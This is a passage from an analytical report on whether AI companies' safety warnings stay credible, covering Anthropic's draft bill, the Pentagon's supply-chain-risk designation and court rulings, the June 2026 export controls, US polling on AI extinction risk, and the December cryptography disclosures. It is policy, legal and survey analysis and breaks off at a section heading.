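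Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

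The danger that Anthropic describes is hard to classify as "imminent." A warning that AI might cause extinction within ten years doesn't specify a model or a date, so the September warnings could hardly have justified blocking anything under the company's own bill.

The main alternative to Anthropic's draft bill was the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It sets standards for the outside evaluators who would check companies' models, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a court deciding whether to block a model under the draft would also have to consider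 how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing in the draft told the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The capture charge does not predict this behaviour, because light rules would help Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. The behaviour fits a different kind of leverage, in which alarm makes Congress eager to pass a law and the company supplies a mild one that overrides stricter state laws. Hashim feared that outcome, though he thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' own security and on models that escape control.

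Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft put months-old proposals into legal language, that its damage thresholds came from California law, and that Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to include. He also argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. The company promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

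Fear of abuse is a believable motive for a company that had fought the government in court and then had its models restricted. It better explains the draft's role for the courts than its override of state laws. Mowshowitz accepted that the government might abuse a power to stop models, but he thought officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because a catastrophe could be irreversible. The draft looked to him like a choice to put business interests first.

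The reaction is some of the clearest evidence in the AI record linking suspected motives to lost trust, though it comes from a handful of commentators. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". These critics already believed that advanced AI was dangerous and had been among Anthropic's most likely allies. They became more suspicious of the company but no less worried about AI, and they responded by demanding a stronger law.

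## Governments' use of security claims against AI companies

Anthropic had its own reasons to fear that officials would misuse a power to stop AI models. The US government restricted the company twice in 2026 on national security grounds. In March, the Department of War (the Pentagon) labelled it a supply chain risk after contract talks over military uses of Claude failed. In June, the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Both cases provide more evidence about motive than about whether the security claims were believed, because companies must obey a government order whether or not they believe the reason for it.

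### How the Pentagon came to label Anthropic a risk

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

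In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, whose company had trained and tested Claude, warned officials that it was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

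On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

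Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote the memorandum that justified the label. Hegseth formally adopted it on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

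When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended these measures in late March, it noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth issued the label twice, under two laws with similar definitions. The later law sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

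| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, take data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
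| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that its security reasons appeared to be a pretext. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the email about a deal, and the changes in the government's reasons. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no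 riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the contract negotiator, provided it instead. Lin found no sign that anyone had considered a milder measure. She had suggested one herself at a hearing in March, saying that if the worry was about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Axios' *Judge questions Pentagon's "troubling" Anthropic actions*). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

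When Lin first ruled against the government in March, Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found ample support for the other designation. They observed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term,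 not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, and Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

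On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided the request by mid-November. Morse predicts that it will agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations.

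### Pretext or real concern at the Pentagon

The two rulings conflict less on the law than they seem to. A company that openly builds limits into its product is hardly "an adversary" subverting a system, but it might be a "person" who manipulates how the product works. The courts do disagree about motive, and much depends on which danger the Pentagon supposedly feared.

Michael's email about a deal is strong evidence that the Department of War's stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also told Lin's court the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for national security systems. A sabotaged model could plant flaws in that software.

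Michael's email makes sense if the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a task at a critical moment, because a contract without restrictions might have removed much of that risk. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, early in the dispute, Claude did pose "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view. But this fear does not explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which the government admitted had no legal basis, or why agencies with no national security role had to stop using Claude.

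In court, the Pentagon said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the label by accepting the new terms, yet Hegseth had offered the company that choice in February. He had used the label as a bargaining threat, and on that evidence it was an instrumental alarm, even if some of the concern behind it was real.

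Officials also suspected Anthropic's motives. Michael wrote that the company was "leveraging" the talks for public relations, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Three days earlier, however, Hegseth had said the company's concerns were understandable. If he meant it, he accepted at least part of a safety warning but distrusted its source and refused to act on it.

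The government put its entire administrative record on the public docket, so unusually little of the official file is secret. The record does not identify the Anthropic executive who reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, or show whether the question was about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Nothing in the record from before the dispute became public discusses a supply chain risk. The only supporting document dated before 2 March is a vendor's background report on Anthropic, from two days after Hegseth's ultimatum.

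### The export controls of June 2026

By June, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on its Mythos models. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and gave selected organisations Mythos 5, which did not have the strictest safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to both. This was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

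The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon alerted senior White House officials on 12 June. That day, Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

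The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded to the concern before the order. A senior official blamed the company's reaction and said its "recklessness" with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It accepted that people could get round Fable's safeguards but said that probably no developer could prevent this completely. It also said Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what officials asked the company to do that day and how it replied.

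Anthropic also argued that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. Cody cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, less often than Mythos Preview had. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts, in a letter to the government, called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of these experts regularly used competing models for the same work, which gave them direct knowledge but also an interest in keeping such tools available.

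The controls ended on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody sees the reversal as a sign that Washington could not sustain a ban while similar abilities were on sale elsewhere. The reversal would also make sense if officials had wanted a flaw fixed and the company had fixed it.

Several facts suggest that the security claim was a pretext. The government acted against one company, with which it was already in court, and left a comparable rival alone. It cut off foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same weakness. But it may have targeted foreigners because export controls apply to access by foreign people and countries.

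The evidence of a real security concern is stronger here than in the Pentagon's case. Researchers at another company raised the alarm. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to sell to the public without safeguards, so a way around them was worrying by the company's own standards, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out. The known condition for lifting the controls was a safety measure rather than a concession on military uses.

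OpenAI's experience also suggests that officials were not acting only to punish Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had approved. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had not planned to do this, and the company said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Still, officials reached an agreement with OpenAI before a general release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

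The evidence behind the June order is much less open to inspection than the Pentagon's court file. The public does not have Amazon's findings or any government test of how much harm the weakness could do. Shortly before the order, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Licensing without published rules

Ten days before the export controls, Trump had signed an executive order in which he asked companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the order calls the arrangement "voluntary" and states that it does not create mandatory licensing, which would need authority from Congress.

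Analysts soon concluded that companies had little choice. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the scheme as an involuntary preapproval system. The foundation had sided with Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but others agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, noted that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also called the scheme a licensing system in practice.

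Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described a "vibes-based system" for deciding what the government would approve (PYMNTS). If officials published the level of danger at which they would block a model, outsiders could check whether they held friendly and hostile companies to the same standard. Without a published standard, even an honest decision can look like a favour or a punishment, much as the terror alerts did when nobody had defined a "high" risk. None of these analysts showed that officials had used approvals as leverage, but officials could do so without anyone being able to tell.

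### Whether people discount later security claims

The Stimson Center argues that the June order lent "further weight to the debate around political motivation" that began with the clash over military uses. It says people should therefore examine limits on access to AI models for their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. This is evidence that suspicion about motives in an earlier dispute can affect how observers read a later claim, but it comes from one think tank.

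The court files contain a broader sample of opinion. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 briefs from outside groups supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Retired senior military officers and former national security officials, who are used to relying on security claims, signed some of the briefs for Anthropic. Cody quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired officers, who called the label "a category error". However, people choose to file such briefs and often have an interest in the outcome, and someone can think a label is unlawful without thinking it is insincere.

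Businesses acted on the government's security label against Anthropic, though they may not have believed it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic afterwards, expressing fear and doubt about the company and the consequences of dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with weapons. These customers may have been afraid of the government rather than of Claude. A security claim can therefore still change behaviour after losing credibility, as long as its source can punish people who ignore it.

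Some government agencies seem to have given the label little weight. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April, as did NASA. The agencies may not have believed that Anthropic was a threat, or they may have thought Mythos was worth the risk.

Judges continued to give weight to the government's claims. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was fighting a war. In September it upheld the designation, a month after Judge Lin found retaliation in the parallel case. These rulings are weak evidence that the judges believed the claims, because the law requires judges to defer to the executive on security even when they have doubts.

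There is little evidence about the effect on allied governments. The June order showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without notice, and the Stimson Center suggested that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead, but it named no government that had done so for that reason. Many countries were already adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt, so a further shift would not by itself show that anyone had stopped believing American warnings. An ally could also believe a warning about Fable and still want a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

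### Whether punishment teaches companies to keep quiet

In April, Anthropic said publicly that its models were unusually good at hacking, and in June the government treated a gap in the models' safeguards as an emergency. A competitor might conclude from this that it should say less about what its own models can do.

Suppose a company finds a dangerous ability in a new model, and a three-week shutdown would cost it $300 million. If reporting the ability raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 15%, the report costs the company $30 million on average. It may accept that cost to prevent an accident or protect its reputation, but it has less reason to do so if competitors stay silent and keep selling. It has more reason to report if outside testers would probably find the ability anyway and the government punishes concealment more heavily than the danger itself.

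The two cases support this argument only in part. Anthropic's openness made the government's fear of Fable more plausible, but Amazon's report triggered the order, and Amazon suffered no known penalty for making it. A developer might conclude that it should give outside researchers less access, and the public would then hear about fewer dangers. The Pentagon case supports the argument more directly, because Anthropic's reasons for refusing the contract included a warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If Lin is right, the government punished the company for repeating such warnings in public.

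Lin concluded that the Pentagon's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, which the government did not contest. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her court that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, later warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. These statements describe what people expect or fear, and none identifies a warning that someone withheld.

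Companies' statements since then count somewhat against the argument. Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, after both clashes, and employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief on Anthropic's behalf. But a general warning about the future gives officials no particular product to restrict. Companies are most likely to withhold specific reports, such as a test result showing what an unreleased model can do, and outsiders cannot count the results that a company never publishes.

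Punishing disclosure may reduce the number of warnings a government hears, but it can also make the remaining ones more believable. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company that did not mean what it said about autonomous weapons could have avoided the label by signing the contract, so Anthropic's refusal is a costly signal of sincerity, although the stand may also have attracted customers and staff who admired it.

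## Surveys and official responses to the AI warnings of late 2026

In September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown, pollsters began asking Americans how dangerous they thought AI was. Most said they were worried, but few trusted the leaders of AI companies. The polls provide evidence mainly on the motive, trust and belief links. Officials' responses to those warnings, and to a very different one in December, provide evidence on the action link.

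### How many people believe in the danger

Estimates of public concern depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June, in which only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

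These results are compatible, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely. The 27% figure comes closest to measuring belief, but that poll took place before the September warnings.

Some people are more pessimistic than the experts who warned them. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. So some of the fear in these polls probably comes from something other than trust in the people giving the warnings, such as a general dislike of AI.

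In the laboratory experiments, a low probability tended to reassure people even when the stakes justified acting. Hubinger's estimate seems to have alarmed people instead. Axios explained that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow development but not stop it.

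Support for a halt was 48% in the Politico poll, which contrasted a pause with continued development. It was 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continued development would apparently accept a slowdown.

### Before and after the September warnings

Repeated poll questions should show whether the new warnings changed many minds. The closest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Pollsters also asked several times about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure for February, YouGov (2026) gives one for May, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing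 too fast* (2026) gives one from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults after the warnings.

| View | Before the September warnings | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% on 19–23 March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53%, published 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI is moving too fast | 63% on 17–23 February (Pew Research Center), 71% on 9–11 May (YouGov) | 64% on 24–28 September (Labow) |

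Opinion on both questions had barely moved since the start of the year, even though Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, as Axios reported. The two-point fall in the Quinnipiac figure is within the margin of error. The answers about pace are harder to compare because three organisations asked the question, and Pew let respondents say they were not sure, which 16% did.

This stability could mean that the warnings confirmed what people already thought, or that people had grown tired of such warnings and ignored them. Neither question mentioned extinction, so people could also have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answers.

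Survey questions more directly about catastrophe give some evidence of growing concern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same (45% and 44%). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings.

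The American trend is the best evidence here against a large cry-wolf effect. AI executives first signed a warning of extinction in 2023, and the companies kept releasing models for the next three years without a catastrophe. If people had counted each year as a false alarm, concern should have fallen, but it did not fall in either group. Kevin Roose's impression in 2024 was that people were starting to discount such predictions. That may have been true of the people he knew, but these figures do not show it happening across the country.

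AI also became much more capable in those years, which gave people a reason to worry unrelated to the companies' credibility. Politics may explain why liberals and conservatives diverged, as it seems to have done with trust in the CDC. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

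The surveys also lack a comparison group. People in every surveyed country have heard warnings about AI from companies that stood to gain from them, so nobody knows whether concern would have risen further if the warnings had come only from disinterested scientists. High concern can also coexist with fatigue, because someone who has feared AI since 2023 may pay less attention to each new alarm. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to measure how the same people respond to a series of similar warnings.

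### Why people think the companies warn

The Politico poll asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents said the leaders genuinely believed it, and 26% said they were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important. Suspicion of the leaders' motives was a minority view, though commentators had voiced it loudly. Axios reported that many people had seen Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

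Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from this poll that the public was largely "buying" what AI leaders said. This overstates the result, because people can think a speaker is sincere but wrong. The 26% who thought the warnings were marketing may also understate suspicion, because someone who thought the companies wanted favourable laws might not have chosen that answer.

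People were much more suspicious of the rules that companies proposed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults conducted on 18–19 June. Asked about the industry's proposed regulations, 43% said they were designed primarily to benefit the companies and 9% said primarily to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure.

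Wording may account for part of the difference, because the answer about benefiting companies also explained how they could benefit, by shaping rules in their own favour. But it makes sense to suspect a proposal more than a warning, because a law can help a company directly, while a warning of extinction helps it only indirectly. Safety advocates drew the same distinction over Anthropic's draft bill, when they came to distrust the company but still feared AI.

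Public support for regulation was high despite distrust of the industry's proposals. In the same survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. People who reject a company's bill because they distrust its motives may want a stricter law rather than no law.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why companies encouraged people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, while smaller majorities mentioned scientific progress or making everyday tasks easier. People evidently attribute several motives to these companies at once, so a poll that makes them choose between sincerity and marketing probably misses those who think the companies are doing both.

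### Distrusting the companies and fearing AI

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have feared AI despite distrusting its leaders.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Both changes were larger among people aged 18 to 29. Their trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

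Unlike tornadoes and the other dangers in the research on false alarms, an AI system may well be more dangerous if the company warning about it is dishonest, because that company also built it. People who distrust an AI company therefore have reason both to doubt its warnings and to fear its products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

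In the earlier worked example, these effects could nearly cancel out. With the base rate held at 5%, suspicion of the source after one false alarm reduced the listener's belief in the next warning from 18% to 9%. If the listener also decided that such an untrustworthy company was twice as likely to cause an emergency, the base rate would rise to 10% and belief after the next warning would be about 17%. This is close to the original 18%, even though the listener would trust the company much less.

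A poll that found both distrust and fear could therefore reflect a strong cry-wolf effect that something else had offset. Researchers could separate the cry-wolf effect from any offsetting influence by showing randomly chosen groups the same warning attributed to different sources, such as an AI company, a former employee or a university scientist, but none of these polls did so.

The closest survey evidence is *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. Respondents heard Elon Musk's warning that AI was "a fundamental existential risk" and then said whether they trusted him to manage that risk. Many thought the warning was serious, but a majority did not trust Musk to deal with it. Several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about. This is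 evidence that people can judge a danger separately from the person describing it. Because everyone heard the warning from Musk, the survey can't show whether they would have found someone else more convincing.

Slingshot Strategies also described Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War and then asked about AI in war. People from both parties praised Anthropic, and some took the department's blacklisting as proof that the company was right, as the theory of costly signals predicts. However, the question included Anthropic's reasons but not the government's.

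### Who should judge the danger

More people chose the government than AI companies as a judge of safety in Verasight's survey, which took place a week after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models. Asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

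By then, specialists were asking whether the order had a political motive. If the public shared that suspicion, it did not lead more people to side with the company. But most people had not followed the dispute, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would react to a security claim they saw as a pretext.

In a Fox News poll from December 2025, a clear majority wanted some part of government to oversee AI but disagreed about which part. State governments received 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. The technology industry was the most popular single choice, at 28%.

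People could prefer the government and still expect it to fail. In the May survey by CBS News, two thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure people used AI appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. If people stopped believing the companies' warnings, they would have no official source that most of them already trusted.

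### Why belief may not lead to action

Poll respondents can support regulation without giving anything up, so their support is weak evidence of protective action. The Argument's survey made respondents choose their two most important issues, and only 6% chose AI. Of all voters, 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did rank it there, or about 7% of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the share among voters as a whole. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but it could not be high.

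Disbelief can't explain this, since these voters had just said they thought extinction was likely. They may not have meant it literally, or may have seen nothing useful to do about it. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). A government that saw little public action after a warning could easily mistake this kind of resignation for a loss of credibility.

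### President Trump's dismissal

Officials can act on AI, so their response is a better test of the action link. ABC News reported in September that President Trump had dismissed the talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling the talk a hoax questions the warners' honesty as well as their judgement.

But Trump also feared that a slowdown would give China an advantage, according to Fortune, and that reason for rejecting one didn't depend on anyone's honesty. Under the cost-loss rule, refusing to act on even a fairly credible warning can be justified if the drawbacks of acting are large enough. Showing that the companies had lost credibility with Trump because of earlier alarms would also require evidence that he once took such warnings more seriously.

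He was not following public opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, and in the Politico poll, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Other politicians responded very differently to the same warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI and invited senators to a briefing on its "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported.

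### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

Three months later, parts of the same government acted quickly on a warning from the same two companies. On 5 December 2026, the companies announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public.

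The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

On 2 December, before the joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The British agency saw no immediate threat.

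Officials judged what the companies told them about cryptography case by case. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break those standards, and on 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in them. Government specialists saw no reason to change course, though within the same week they had treated another discovery as a reason to hurry.

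| | Extinction warnings, September | Cryptographic weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|
| Who heard first | The public | The US government |
| Whether specialists could check the claim | Not directly | Yes, if they saw the mathematics |
| What the warning called for | Slower AI development and new laws | A faster move to existing standards |
| What the companies could gain | Favourable rules, publicity | Publicity for their models' abilities |
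| Response | Dismissal by Trump, interest in Congress | Urgent advice from the NSA, confirmation from Britain |

The companies' possible gain does not explain the difference well. A statement that unreleased models had found flaws in the internet's cryptography was also excellent publicity, and Anthropic and OpenAI were no less self-interested in December than in September. Agreement between competitors doesn't explain it either, because the two companies had also agreed in September that development should slow down.

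It probably mattered more that the claim could be checked. Whether a mathematical attack works doesn't depend on its discoverer's motives, so the NSA's cryptographers could test it without judging the companies' honesty. In models of strategic communication, this is verifiable disclosure rather than cheap talk. The public couldn't check the claim because the algorithms and methods were secret, so it had to trust the companies and the agencies. Britain's confirmation helped, but it followed an American briefing and may not have been fully independent.

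The remedy was also much easier to accept. Replacement standards already existed and governments had planned to adopt them anyway, so they only had to do it sooner. A slowdown in AI development would have conflicted with the president's policy on China, and there was no agreed way to carry one out. The same proof might have met much more resistance if the companies had said that the only protection was to stop training new models.

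The two warnings also reached different people. Trump is a politician who was answering a public argument, while the NSA employs specialists to find and repair this kind of weakness. The contrast may reflect how specialists and politicians differ rather than what makes a warning credible. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most.

The December response suggests that some officials still listened to AI companies after years of suspect alarms. It is much weaker evidence of how officials would treat a warning that nobody can check, such as a company's report that its next model might escape control. Even for cryptography, the action so far has mostly been advice and deadlines. Thousands of network operators, many of whom will never see the proof, have the harder job of replacing the vulnerable algorithms.

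## Practices that may keep AI warnings believable

The NSA's cryptographers could check the December warning themselves, but most people who hear an alarm about AI have to trust whoever raises it. Other fields have developed ways to make warnings more trustworthy, and AI companies have begun to copy some of them. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, and much of it shows that a practice makes reports more accurate or more frequent, not that people are more likely to believe them.

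### Confirmation by someone who does not gain

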